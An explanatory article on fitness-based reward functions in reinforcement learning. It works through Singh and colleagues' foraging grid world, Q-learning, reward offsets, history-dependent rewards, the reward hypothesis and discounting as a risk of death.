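# Fitness-Based Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning

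## What are fitness and reward, and how do they differ?

A fitness-based reward function rewards a reinforcement learning agent so that its rewards over a lifetime add up to its evolutionary fitness. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a stream of numbers, called rewards, that measure how well it is doing. Fitness, a term from biology, is roughly success in leaving descendants. In their 2010 paper *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues asked what rewards natural selection would favour in an animal that learns. The obvious candidate was a reward based directly on fitness, which they used as the baseline for judging other rewards. Fitness and reward both rise when things go well for the agent, but the agent learns from reward, while fitness determines which rewards natural selection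 favours.

### A small foraging world

One of the simulated worlds that Singh and colleagues built is simple enough to illustrate the basic terms. The learner, called the *agent*, moves around a six-by-six grid that barriers divide into four connected rooms. Two of the grid's corners each have a box. The agent's *actions* are to move north, south, east or west, to open a box, and to eat. Everything the agent acts on is its *environment*. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent must eat during that step because the food escapes once the box is fully open. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 at each step.

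At every step the agent observes its position, whether it is hungry, how far open each box is, and whether there is food in its square. In this world the observation includes everything that affects what happens next, so it can serve as the *state*. In other worlds an agent has to work out the state from its observations so far. A *policy* is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. The *history*, written h, is the full sequence of observations and actions, and in one version of the experiment it covers a lifetime of 10,000 steps. Many reinforcement learning tasks are divided into *episodes*, separate attempts after which the world resets, like games of chess. The forager's life is not divided this way, but a lifetime can contain many episodes, and *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) defines a lifetime that way.

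The *reward function* produces one number at each step. Suppose that it pays 1 when the agent eats and 0 otherwise. The agent then tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later rewards scaled down by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Singh and colleagues set γ to 0.99. At that value, a meal counts for about 90% as much if it comes ten steps later, and about 37% as much if it comes a hundred steps later.

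A *value function* estimates the return the agent can expect from a given state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes reward as a measure of performance at the moment and value as a measure of performance in the long run. A forager standing in front of a closed box receives no reward for being there, but the state has a high value because a meal is two actions away.

The forager learns its values by Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, its current estimate of the return from taking that action in that state and acting as well as it can afterwards. After each step it revises one entry:

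new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, b)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and the maximum is over all actions b available there. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. Suppose the agent eats from a half-open box when its estimate for eating there is 0.2, the best entry for the next state is 0.5, and α is 0.1. The new entry is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 × 0.5) = 0.3295. The estimate rises because the reward plus the discounted value of the next state is 1.495, which is more than the old estimate of 0.2.

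The agent usually picks the action with the highest entry in the table, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random to keep exploring. The table converges on the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, but it may not converge within a life of 10,000 steps.

### Fitness in biology and in computing

Biologists have had trouble defining fitness precisely. Darwin's theory explains adaptation by the greater reproductive success of fitter organisms, but the explanation is circular if "fitter" means only "leaves more offspring". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry, most philosophers of biology avoid this circularity by treating an individual's fitness as a propensity, a probabilistic disposition to reproduce. A very fit animal can still die in a landslide before it breeds,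 just as a fragile glass may never break.

Expected number of offspring is the natural way to put a figure on the propensity, but it fails in some cases. The philosopher Robert Brandon compared an organism that has two offspring every year with one that alternates between one and three. The averages are equal. Over any two years, though, the steady line multiplies by 2 × 2 = 4 and the fluctuating one by 1 × 3 = 3, and by the tenth generation there are 512 descendants against 243 (nine rounds of breeding, the first of them in a three-offspring year). Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey therefore define fitness over whole lines of descent, as a long-run growth rate:

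fitness = exp( limit, as t grows, of (1/t) × expected value of ln φ(t) )

where φ(t) is the number of descendants alive at time t and the expectation runs over all the lineages the organism might found. For Brandon's steady breeder this gives 2, and for the fluctuating one √3, or about 1.73. The limit does not always exist, and if every possible lineage eventually dies out the answer is 0.

Other definitions attach fitness to a trait instead of an individual. Under the definition in *A unified framework for measuring selection on cellular lineages and traits*, a trait has a fitness of 1.5 if 100 carriers leave 150 descendants on average. *Different proxies, different stories?*, a study of bighorn sheep, finds that most modern definitions, despite their differences, are meant to capture the expected representation of an individual's genes in some future population. Nobody can observe that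 quantity directly in a living animal, so field biologists use things they can count. *Individuals' expected genetic contributions to future generations*, a study of song sparrows, describes how hard it has been to make the concept measurable in the wild.

In computing, fitness is whatever the experimenter chooses to score. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, a network's fitness depends on how accurately it classifies test examples and on the probability that the copies it makes of itself work. Singh and colleagues define a *fitness function* F more generally, as any function that takes a lifetime history h and returns one number, F(h). For the forager, F(h) is the number of meals it eats in its life. They call this a surrogate for reproductive success and note that they could have counted births instead.

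On the propensity view, biological fitness is an expectation over the lives an organism might lead, while F(h) is the score of one life that an agent did lead. A lucky agent can have a high F(h) even with a poor reward function, so Singh and colleagues compare reward functions by their *expected* fitness, which they estimate by averaging F(h) over many simulated lifetimes. This average is closer to what biologists mean by fitness than the score of a single life is.

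### A verdict on a life, and a signal within it

Two foragers with the same learning rule in the same world can have different reward functions. Suppose the first receives 1 for each meal, and the second receives 1 for each meal plus 0.2 whenever it gets a box half-open. Their tables will fill up differently, and they will probably end up behaving differently. But both have the same fitness function, which is the number of meals eaten. A forager that ate 300 times has a fitness of 300, even if it also received rewards for getting boxes half-open.

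Fitness is an outside observer's evaluation of the agent's whole life. The agent need not receive it, and the Q-learning update does not use it. The agent receives reward at every step, and reward is the only evaluation the update uses. Reward also gives information about individual steps, whereas a single total for 10,000 steps does not show which ones were good. The discount factor is part of the agent's learning method and does not apply to fitness, so a meal near the end of life adds exactly as much to F(h) as a meal near the beginning.

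Fitness and reward are less sharply separated in the foraging world than in general. Meals accumulate one at a time, so an observer can keep a running tally and calculate an agent's fitness partway through its life. A fitness-based reward function gives the agent that tally as reward, step by step. This would be much harder with a fitness function that counted surviving grandchildren.

### Primary and secondary reward

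The forager has its reward function from the first step of its life, and learning never changes it. Singh and colleagues match it to what psychologists call *primary* reward, which animals have evolved to find rewarding because it bears on reproduction. The taste of sugar is a standard example. *Secondary* reward is learned. Something that reliably predicts a primary reward becomes rewarding itself, as the sound of a tin opener does for a cat.

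The value function plays this second role in reinforcement learning, as the earlier arithmetic shows. Opening a closed box gives no reward. Suppose the agent's table has an entry of 0 for opening the box and 0.3295 for eating at a half-open box, which is the highest entry for that state. The next time the agent opens the box, the entry for opening it becomes 0.1 × (0 + 0.99 × 0.3295), or about 0.033, because opening the box leads to food. With repetition, the value spreads back to the squares beside the box and then to the route across the grid.

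Singh and colleagues conclude that curiosity is a primary reward. This contradicts the psychologist Clark Hull's drive theory, which implied that animals learn all their subtler motives, including curiosity and play, as ways to get food and safety. Singh and colleagues review the evidence against that theory. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and will cross an electrified grid to do it. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring is useful. A secondary reward also fades unless the primary one keeps following it, and the appeal of exploring does not fade in that way. The conclusion matters for the argument about fitness because it means that animals have built-in rewards for some behaviour that produces neither offspring nor food at the time.

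In an animal, the *reward signal* that drives learning is the activity of neurons, not an object such as a food pellet. Textbook diagrams can cause a second confusion here by showing reward arriving from the environment. *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, by Barto, Singh and Lewis, gives the example of food, which produces a signal that depends on how sated the animal is as well as on the food itself. In this sense, all of an animal's reward signals come from inside its body. To fit animals into the reinforcement learning picture, one has to define the agent as only the part of the animal that learns and decides. Its environment then has an external part, which is the world outside the skin, and an internal part, which is the rest of the body and brain, including the circuits that generate reward. Those circuits evolved, so natural selection can change what an animal finds rewarding.

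### Two nested searches

Reinforcement learning theory requires little of a reward function beyond bounded values, and for a long time it left open where reward functions come from. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, addressed this question with an evolutionary framework, which the 2010 paper extends. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, credits them with stating the question plainly and answers that people have supplied the rewards in every reinforcement learning environment known to Mathewson. For animals, the usual answer is evolution. Some theories derive reward from the body's need to keep variables such as temperature near a set point, but *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that these theories still need evolution to explain the set points.

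The evolutionary approach uses two nested searches. Within a lifetime, the agent has a fixed reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high return. The outer search runs across lifetimes and looks for a reward function under which agents end up with high fitness.

1. Choose a reward function from the set of candidates.
2. Place the two boxes in randomly chosen corners and give the agent a fresh table of values.
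3. Let the agent live and learn for a whole lifetime under that reward function.
4. Count the meals, which gives F(h).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 in many sampled worlds and average the results.
6. Move on to the next candidate, and keep the one with the highest average.

Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 candidate reward functions this way. They used near-exhaustive search because it was simple, but the framework allows other methods for the outer search, such as natural selection.

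The two searches capture different facts about the world. Two identical boxes can be placed in four corners in six ways, and the placement changes from one lifetime to the next, so no fixed reward for visiting a particular corner could help in every world. The agent therefore has to learn where the boxes are during its lifetime. In all six worlds, however, food comes only from opening a closed box, so a reward function can build in that fact.

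Researchers had combined evolution and learning in this way well before 2009. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a 1991 algorithm by David Ackley and Michael Littman in which evolution set the starting weights of two neural networks, one for choosing actions and one for evaluating situations. During an agent's life, learning adjusted the action network using the evaluation network, which stayed fixed. Singh and colleagues distinguished their 2009 framework from this work because their framework searches for primary reward, whereas Ackley and Littman's algorithm evolved secondary reward directly.

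Recent work uses the same two-level design. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an evolutionary outer loop tunes how the weights on several reward components change over time, while a standard learning algorithm trains agents in the inner loop. *Habitats* (2026) evolves reward functions written as short Python programs. Each new program is used to train a newly initialised policy. When a program and its policy survive into the next generation, the policy's parameters are frozen.

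## What makes a reward function fitness-based?

In their 2010 paper, Singh and colleagues define the fitness-based reward function, which they write r_F, as the one that translates fitness most directly into reward. The fitness of a lifetime-length history equals the cumulative reward over that history. For a life of T steps,

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = F(h)

where rₜ is the reward at step t. The equation fixes only the total, so several schedules of payment can satisfy it, and an agent that learns during its life may do much better under one schedule than another.

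### The optimal reward equation

The definition belongs to a larger frame for comparing reward functions, which has these parts:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the foraging world |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent, including its learning method and settings | A Q-learner with a given α and ε |
| R_A | The set of reward functions that A can use | Functions of hunger and the state of the two boxes |
| r_A | One reward function from that set | 1 for a meal, 0 otherwise |
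| P(E) | The probability of each environment | Six placements of the boxes, all equally likely |
| E | The environment drawn for one life | Boxes in two particular corners |
| ⟨A(r_A), E⟩ | The interaction of A, learning from r_A, with E | The random process that generates a life |
| h | The history that comes out of it | One life of 10,000 steps |
| F(h) | The fitness of that history | The number of meals |

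The optimal reward function r∗ is then

r∗ = arg max over r_A ∈ R_A of 𝔼[F(h)], with E ∼ P(E) and h ∼ ⟨A(r_A), E⟩

The sign ∼ means "drawn at random from", 𝔼 is the expected value, and arg max gives the reward function for which that value is highest. The expectation averages over which environment the agent is placed in and over what happens there, which varies because moves sometimes fail, boxes close at random and the agent explores at random.

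Singh and colleagues put few conditions on these parts. The environments can be any set in which time runs in discrete steps. R_A must include r_F, and the agent's internal architecture must be able to represent every reward function in R_A. Because R_A includes r_F, the optimal reward function by definition can never have lower expected fitness than r_F. The definition does not show how often some other reward function does better than r_F, or by how much.

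### Paying the increments

Building r_F requires a fitness score for unfinished lives as well as finished ones. Let hₜ be the history up to step t. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) write it as a₀o₁a₁o₂ and so on, so each step adds one action and one observation. The history h₀ is empty because the agent hasn't done anything yet, and h_T is the whole life h. The construction has three steps.

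1. Give the empty history a score of 0, so that F(h₀) = 0.
2. After every step, score the history so far.
3. Pay the agent the change in the score: rₜ = F(hₜ) − F(hₜ₋₁).

The rewards then add up to

[F(h₁) − F(h₀)] + [F(h₂) − F(h₁)] + … + [F(h_T) − F(h_T₋₁)] = F(h_T) − F(h₀) = F(h)

Every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum.

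Singh and colleagues describe a fitness function that counts children. A matching reward function gives 1 for the state that results from the birth of a child and 0 for every other state. If an animal has children at steps 2,000, 5,500 and 9,000, its score rises by 1 at each of those steps and its lifetime total is 3. This also works for a score that can fall. If fitness is the number of children alive at the end of the parent's life, each birth adds 1, each death of a child subtracts 1, and the total is the number of surviving children.

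### Paying everything at the end

Some fitness functions score only complete lives. The same construction still works if every unfinished life gets a score of 0. The agent then receives a reward of 0 until its last step, when it receives all of F(h). Any intermediate scores give the right total, as long as the first score is 0 and the last is F(h). Potential-based shaping, a technique for hand-designed rewards, is based on choosing helpful intermediate scores.

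If the forager receives its reward in increments, it gets a reward of 1 when it eats its first meal. This changes its table of values, and it has the rest of its life to use what it has learned. If it instead receives a single reward at the end of its life, every update before the last one uses a reward of 0. The table's entries start as tiny random numbers, and nothing in the agent's experience raises the entries for actions that lead to food. The reward comes when there are no steps left, so the agent lives its whole life as if it had no reward function and would probably eat only by accident.

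Other agents could make some use of the final reward. An agent that knew its reward function in advance and had a model of the world could plan for it. An agent that kept its table for another life could also learn from the reward, but it would have only one number to judge 10,000 actions.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) takes a distinction from Jonathan Sorg, who co-wrote the 2010 paper. Reward can define the task, and it can also supply the "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn the task. Rewarding each increment of fitness defines the same task as giving the whole reward at the end, but it guides learning differently. The 2010 definition covers only the task. When fitness comes in hundreds of small increments, as it does with meals, rewarding each one also gives the agent plenty of guidance. For an animal that has two offspring in its life,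 incremental rewards are little more informative than a single reward at the end.

### Scale and offset

The reward values themselves are also not unique. Singh and colleagues observe that a direct translation of the forager's fitness would pay some amount c > 0 on a step with a meal and any lower amount d on every other step. A life of T steps with n meals then has a total reward of

nc + (T − n)d = n(c − d) + Td

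If all lives have the same length, Td is the same for all. Since c − d is positive, a life with more meals always has a higher total, and the reward ranks lives exactly as fitness does.

The ranking can go wrong if some agents die early. Take c = 1 and d = −0.05, a small penalty for each step without food, and compare two lives:

- 10 meals in 300 steps: 10 × 1.05 − 300 × 0.05 = −4.5
- 4 meals and death at step 60: 4 × 1.05 − 60 × 0.05 = 1.2

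The first forager has two and a half times the fitness of the second but a much lower total reward. With these values, staying alive raises the total only if the agent eats more often than once every 21 steps (1.05 divided by 0.05), so an agent that eats less often would maximise its total reward by dying.

A positive d has the opposite problem, since it can give a long life with few meals more reward than a shorter, more successful one. With d = 0.05, an agent that eats 4 times in 300 steps collects 18.8, while one that eats 10 times in 60 steps collects only 12.5.

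Researchers have encountered both faults in practice. *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks, includes a world in which the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. The task has two versions whose rewards differ only by a constant. The agent should keep moving between the first two states when every reward is +1, and end the episode immediately when every reward is −1.

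*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports the same effect in agents that learned to imitate demonstrations. Agents whose learned rewards were always positive failed at the task, and every episode ran to the time limit. In worlds with several ways to end an episode, agents with always-negative rewards finished sooner than agents with neutral rewards but succeeded less often.

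Singh and colleagues say that adding a constant to a reward function never changes optimal behaviour. That holds in their worlds, where nothing the agent does can shorten its life. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) states that adding the same constant to every reward changes the problem in episodic tasks, but not in tasks that never end. Even in tasks that never end, the constant can affect learning. The same study cites an experiment in which DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table, performed poorly on two small tasks when all the rewards were shifted by the same constant.

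Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, note that in standard utility theory you can multiply a utility function by a positive number and add a constant without changing its meaning, because it still ranks all the options the same way. But the constant has to be the same for every outcome. Adding d to the reward at every step adds Td to the total over a life of T steps, so lives of different lengths have different amounts added.

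Two simple changes fix this. One is to set d to 0, so that a step without food gives the same reward as a step after death. The other is to keep giving d after death until a fixed final step. In the earlier example, the forager that died at step 60 would then receive −0.05 per step for another 240 steps and finish with −10.8, below the longer-lived forager's −4.5. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) addresses a related problem in reward functions learned from people's preferences, where the data do not determine the constant. It treats a finished task as continuing forever in a final state with a reward of 0, which gives the other values a fixed reference point.

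Read strictly, the definition allows only a reward of 1 when the agent has just eaten and 0 at all other times. In the 2010 experiments by Singh and colleagues, "fitness-based" means more loosely that the reward depends only on whether the step added to fitness. In one condition, the best reward function they classed as fitness-based gives 0.7 when the agent has just eaten and −0.005 at all other times. A forager that ate 300 times in 10,000 steps would receive a total of 161.5 under it, compared with 300 under the strict definition.

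In their 2009 paper, Singh and colleagues had already separated a "simple" class, with a positive reward for events that add to fitness and 0 for everything else, from a wider class with any two values. They included the wider class because a Q-learner starts with entries close to 0, so adding an offset to the rewards changes how it explores. For the agent in their second 2010 experiment, which calculates a full plan at every step, all the fitness-based rewards gave the same policy, so they used 1 and 0.

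### When an increment depends on the past

A meal always adds 1 to the forager's fitness, whatever happened before, but not all fitness functions are like this. The 2009 paper describes a world with food in one corner and water in another, in which fitness goes up by 1 for every step on which the agent is not hungry. The current state is enough to determine that increment. Suppose instead that fitness is the smaller of two totals, food eaten and water drunk, as it might be for an animal that needs a unit of each to produce an egg. A short life could then go like this:

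| Step | Action | Food | Water | Fitness so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Eat | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Drink | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Drink | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | Drink | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | Eat | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The increments still add up to the fitness of 3, but the same act earns different amounts at different times. A *Markov* reward function depends only on the agent's most recent experience, so no Markov reward function for eating and drinking could produce the last column.

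The only information the reward function needs from the history is the food total minus the water total. The reward is 1 for drinking when that difference is positive, 1 for eating when it is negative, and 0 otherwise. Adding the difference to the state makes the reward Markov again.

The agent also needs this information. A forager halfway between food and water should go to whichever it has had less of, and it cannot work that out from its position. If the reward function depends on how much the agent has eaten and drunk but the agent has no record of this, drinking will sometimes be rewarded and sometimes not, for no reason the agent can detect.

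Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) turn this into a general method in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*. They start with a task whose objective is some function of all the rewards, such as the smallest one, and build an equivalent ordinary task in which the reward at each step is the change in that function's value. The new state includes whatever summary of past rewards is needed to compute this change. They prove that any policy has the same expected return in both tasks, so standard learning methods and their guarantees still apply. They also give a two-step example in which the best second action depends on the first reward, and earlier methods that left out the extra state failed on it.

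A suitable summary always exists, because one can store every past reward, but then the state grows with the length of the agent's life. Many objectives need much less storage. For example, a maximum needs only the highest value so far, and an average needs only a sum and a count.

Nägele and colleagues tried the method on a simulated lunar lander with a penalty for its highest speed during the flight. The penalty increases only when the lander exceeds its previous top speed. Agents trained this way balanced landing well and staying slow better than agents penalized for their squared speed at every step. In a second test, the objective was the Sharpe ratio, an investor's average gain divided by its standard deviation. Agents that received exact increments scored 13.33 on the training years, against 10.51 for agents with a standard approximation, but the two groups did about equally well on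 later years (0.51 and 0.53).

If fitness is the number of descendants, the reward function also has to include the current count. Brandon's steady breeder doubles its number of descendants every year. The first doubling takes the count from 1 to 2, for a reward of 1, while the tenth takes it from 512 to 1,024, for a reward of 512. If fitness is the *logarithm* of the count, the reward for every doubling is ln 2, about 0.69, and the reward function doesn't need to track the count.

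But switching to the logarithm changes the goal. An even chance of 1 or 9 descendants has a higher expected count than a guaranteed 4 (5 against 4) but a lower expected logarithm (1.10 against 1.39). Pence and Ramsey define fitness using the average of the logarithm, so the reward without memory is the right one for their definition.

A *reward machine* is a common tool when the relevant part of the past is a short list of situations. It consists of a finite set of memory states, a rule for moving between them as events occur, and a reward for each move. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes it as keeping just enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov. In that paper's mining example, reaching the marketplace gives a reward of 1 if the agent has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. The agent can also use this memory, and *Reward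 Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that adding the machine's state to the agent's observation makes the environment Markovian.

Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, point out that finite machines cannot in general express tasks that involve counting, so they use a specification language with built-in memory instead. For food and water, a finite machine is enough if life has a fixed maximum length, but it would need up to 20,001 states for a life of 10,000 steps. If life has no maximum length, no finite machine is enough.

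In other cases the agent's history does not contain the necessary information. For example, an animal may never learn how many of its grandchildren survived. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) allows for this by letting an outside designer, who may observe more than the agent does, work out the reward and supply it.

### Which goals can a single number express?

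Bowling and colleagues examine Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, the conjecture that any goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over histories, and ask what conditions those preferences must meet for the hypothesis to be true.

Their starting point is four conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced for rational choice:

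- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity*: preferences do not run in circles.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that meet these conditions correspond to the expected value of some utility function u(h). Bowling and colleagues then define the reward for a step as the resulting change in u, which is the telescoping construction with utility in place of fitness. A designer who ranks agents by expected fitness meets all four conditions because F is already a utility function. So a fitness-based reward always exists if the reward can depend on the whole history.

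For a Markov reward they add a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Write x·h for the history that begins with step x and continues as h. The five conditions together hold exactly when there is a reward r(x) and a discount γ(x) between 0 and 1, both depending only on the step x, such that

u(x·h) = r(x) + γ(x) · u(h)

In other words, a step can add a fixed amount and scale everything after it by γ, but it cannot change which of two continuations is better. The number of meals satisfies this condition with γ = 1, but the smaller of the food and water counts does not satisfy it for any γ. Under that measure, the one-step histories "eat" and "drink" both have a fitness of 0. With a meal added before each, "eat, eat" still has a fitness of 0, but "eat, drink" has a fitness of 1. The condition rules this out because the original difference in fitness was 0, and multiplying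 0 by any γ gives 0.

The Markov reward given by the theorem is unique up to a positive scale factor, so a designer can give a reward of 2 for every meal instead of 1, but cannot add a constant to the reward at every step. The theorem's preferences cover histories of every length, and such an offset can change the preference between histories of different lengths.

Abel and colleagues (2021) started from behaviour instead of histories, and asked whether a Markov reward can make a chosen set of policies better than all the others. With two states and two actions, suppose the acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so the two policies that repeat an action are also optimal, and no Markov reward can separate the acceptable policies from the rest. The same problem arises when an agent on a grid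 must keep moving in one direction, whichever it is, and the state records only the agent's position.

Such cases are common. In nearly all of the small random environments that Abel and colleagues tested, some of the randomly chosen policy sets were impossible to express. But their result only covers reward functions without memory. For example, a fitness function can give 1 to a life in which every move was in the same direction and 0 to any other, and a reward function that stores the first direction can express this.

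A goal that violates independence has no fitness function, and therefore no fitness-based reward, even with added memory. Suppose a designer wants as many meals as possible, provided that the risk of an early death is no more than 1%. Policy A averages 10 meals with a 1% risk, and policy B averages 20 meals with a 2% risk, so the designer chooses A. Mixing each policy half and half with staying in a safe place and eating nothing gives an average of 5 meals with a 0.5% risk for A, and 10 meals with a 1% risk for B. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the designer now chooses the one with B. Bowling and colleagues give an example of this kind for goals with constraints. The risk limit applies to the distribution of possible lives, and no score for individual lives can reproduce this ranking when averaged.

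*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) works out exact conditions for three groups of difficult tasks: those with several objectives, those that are sensitive to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* argues that evolution avoids the problem of several objectives, which might seem to apply to fitness too because an animal needs food, water, safety and a mate. Organisms appear to be built for many purposes, such as flight and vision, but selection applies only one basic test, survival to reproductive age.

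That argument is about populations under selection, and only part of it applies to a single learner's reward. That part applies because an animal's needs all affect how many descendants it leaves, which gives them a common scale. Engineers often have no such scale. Bowling and colleagues mention an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Whoever writes its fitness function must decide how many minutes of delay are worth a given reduction in crash risk.

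## How is reward added up over a lifetime?

A fitness-based reward function specifies what an agent's rewards should add up to over its whole life. Most learning methods maximise a different sum, which may cover only one episode or give later rewards less weight. An agent trained this way can maximise the wrong total even if the reward at each step is correct.

### Episode return and lifetime return

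*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* defines two returns with the same form. For an episode of n steps and a lifetime of T steps, they are

episode return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

lifetime return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T

If γ is 1 and the reward is fitness-based, the lifetime return is exactly F(h).

The lifetime return starts at the agent's first step, so it includes the period before the agent has learned anything. Suppose one forager eats nothing for 4,000 steps while it explores, and then eats 8 meals every 100 steps. A second forager eats nothing for 500 steps and then eats 6 meals every 100 steps. The first has the better final behaviour, but in a life of 10,000 steps it eats 480 meals and the second eats 570. A score for final behaviour leaves out the first forager's 4,000 steps without food, in which it would have eaten 320 meals at its later rate. If both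 lived for 20,000 steps, the first would eat 1,280 meals and the second 1,170. Their totals are equal at 14,500 steps, so how much learning is worthwhile depends on how long the agent will live.

Maximizing the lifetime return can also require accepting a loss that would be a mistake if only the current episode counted. In one of the paper's test worlds, a lifetime has 50 episodes, and each episode ends when the agent reaches an object or runs out of time. The values of objects A and C are set randomly for each lifetime, A's between −1 and 1 and C's between 0 and 0.5. An agent that considers one episode at a time should always choose C, which is worth 0.25 on average, compared with 0 for A. Over 50 episodes it collects 12.5 on average. An agent that tries each object once and then keeps returning to the better one collects about 19.3, although its first two episodes together earn less on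 average than two visits to C.

These figures leave out discounting. The paper's own experiments searched for rewards that raise lifetime return, but they discounted that return by a factor of 0.99 per step, so their objective was not quite total lifetime fitness.

### One meal now or ten meals later

Because fitness has no discount, an agent that discounts can make choices that lower its fitness. Suppose that the forager of Singh and colleagues, with its γ of 0.99, must choose between one meal now and ten meals that arrive together 300 steps later:

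- One meal now: fitness 1, discounted value 1
- Ten meals in 300 steps: fitness 10, discounted value 10 × 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.49

An agent that has learned the correct values will take the single meal and give up nine units of fitness. At this discount factor, ten meals are worth more than one only if they are less than about 230 steps away. To prefer the ten meals at 300 steps, the agent would need a discount factor above roughly 0.9924.

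*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) explains that discounting is common because it keeps the total reward finite. Without it, the total may be infinite in a task that never ends, and two infinite totals cannot be compared. The paper also describes a result from the 1960s that in any task with finitely many states and actions, some policy is optimal for every discount factor above a critical value. That value depends on the task and may be higher than 0.99.

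Their preferred alternative is to maximise the average reward per step, which needs no discount factor. For a life of fixed length, the average is the total divided by T, so it ranks lives exactly as fitness does. In the foraging world the choice probably matters little, because a trip between the boxes takes fewer than ten steps on average and discounting only slightly reduces the value of the next meal. The mismatch between discounted reward and fitness is more serious for an animal that must spend a season building a nest before it can breed.

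### Discounting as a risk of death

Discounting gives the correct fitness total when it matches a real risk of death. Suppose an agent dies with probability 1 − γ after each step, whatever it does. It receives its first reward for certain, lives to receive the second with probability γ, and lives to receive the third with probability γ². Its expected *undiscounted* total is therefore

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

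which is the discounted return. With γ = 0.99, the agent lives for 100 steps on average and has a 4.9% chance of surviving the next 300. The ten distant meals then add only 0.49 to its expected fitness, and the single meal is the better choice.

A designer should count the risk of death only once. If the simulation already kills the agent with probability 0.01 per step, and the agent also discounts future reward by a factor of 0.99 per step, it will behave as if the risk were about 0.02.

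The equivalence also requires the risk of death to be the same everywhere. Dewanto and Gallagher give examples of this risk, such as someone shutting down a robot or a natural disaster destroying an engine, and warn that a constant γ may be inaccurate when death depends on states or actions. A forager that can choose between a safe corner and one with a predator needs a discount that varies with its location. Bowling and colleagues' theorem for Markov rewards allows this because its discount γ(x) can depend on the current step.

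The risk of death may also change with age. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) shows that the correct weight for a reward at time t is the probability that the agent is still alive then. For a forager certain to live exactly 10,000 steps, that weight is 1 through the last step and 0 afterwards, which gives the undiscounted total that Singh and colleagues use.

An agent may not know its risk of death. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) expresses the risk as a hazard rate λ, with γ = e^(−λ), and shows that exponential discounting follows if the agent knows λ and λ is constant. An uncertain agent has to average over the possible hazards. If its beliefs about λ follow a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, the weight at time t becomes

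(β / (β + t))^α

With α = 1 and β = 100, the average hazard is still 0.01, but a reward 300 steps away has a weight of 0.25 instead of about 0.05. The ten meals are then worth 2.5, and the agent should wait for them. The weight is higher because the agent might be in a safe world, where it would very probably survive the wait.

### Reproductive value

Biologists discount future offspring for a second reason, which applies even to an animal that is certain to survive. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher defined *reproductive value*, a measure of how much an animal of a given age can still contribute to future generations. Dańko, Burger and colleagues (2018), in *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence*, give the formula, which for an animal of age x is

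V(x) = sum over ages y from x onwards of [l(y) / l(x)] · m(y) · e^(−r(y − x))

Here l(y) is the probability of surviving from birth to age y, m(y) is the average number of offspring at age y, and r is the population's growth rate. The ratio l(y)/l(x) is the probability of surviving from age x to age y, which again discounts for mortality. The last factor discounts for population growth.

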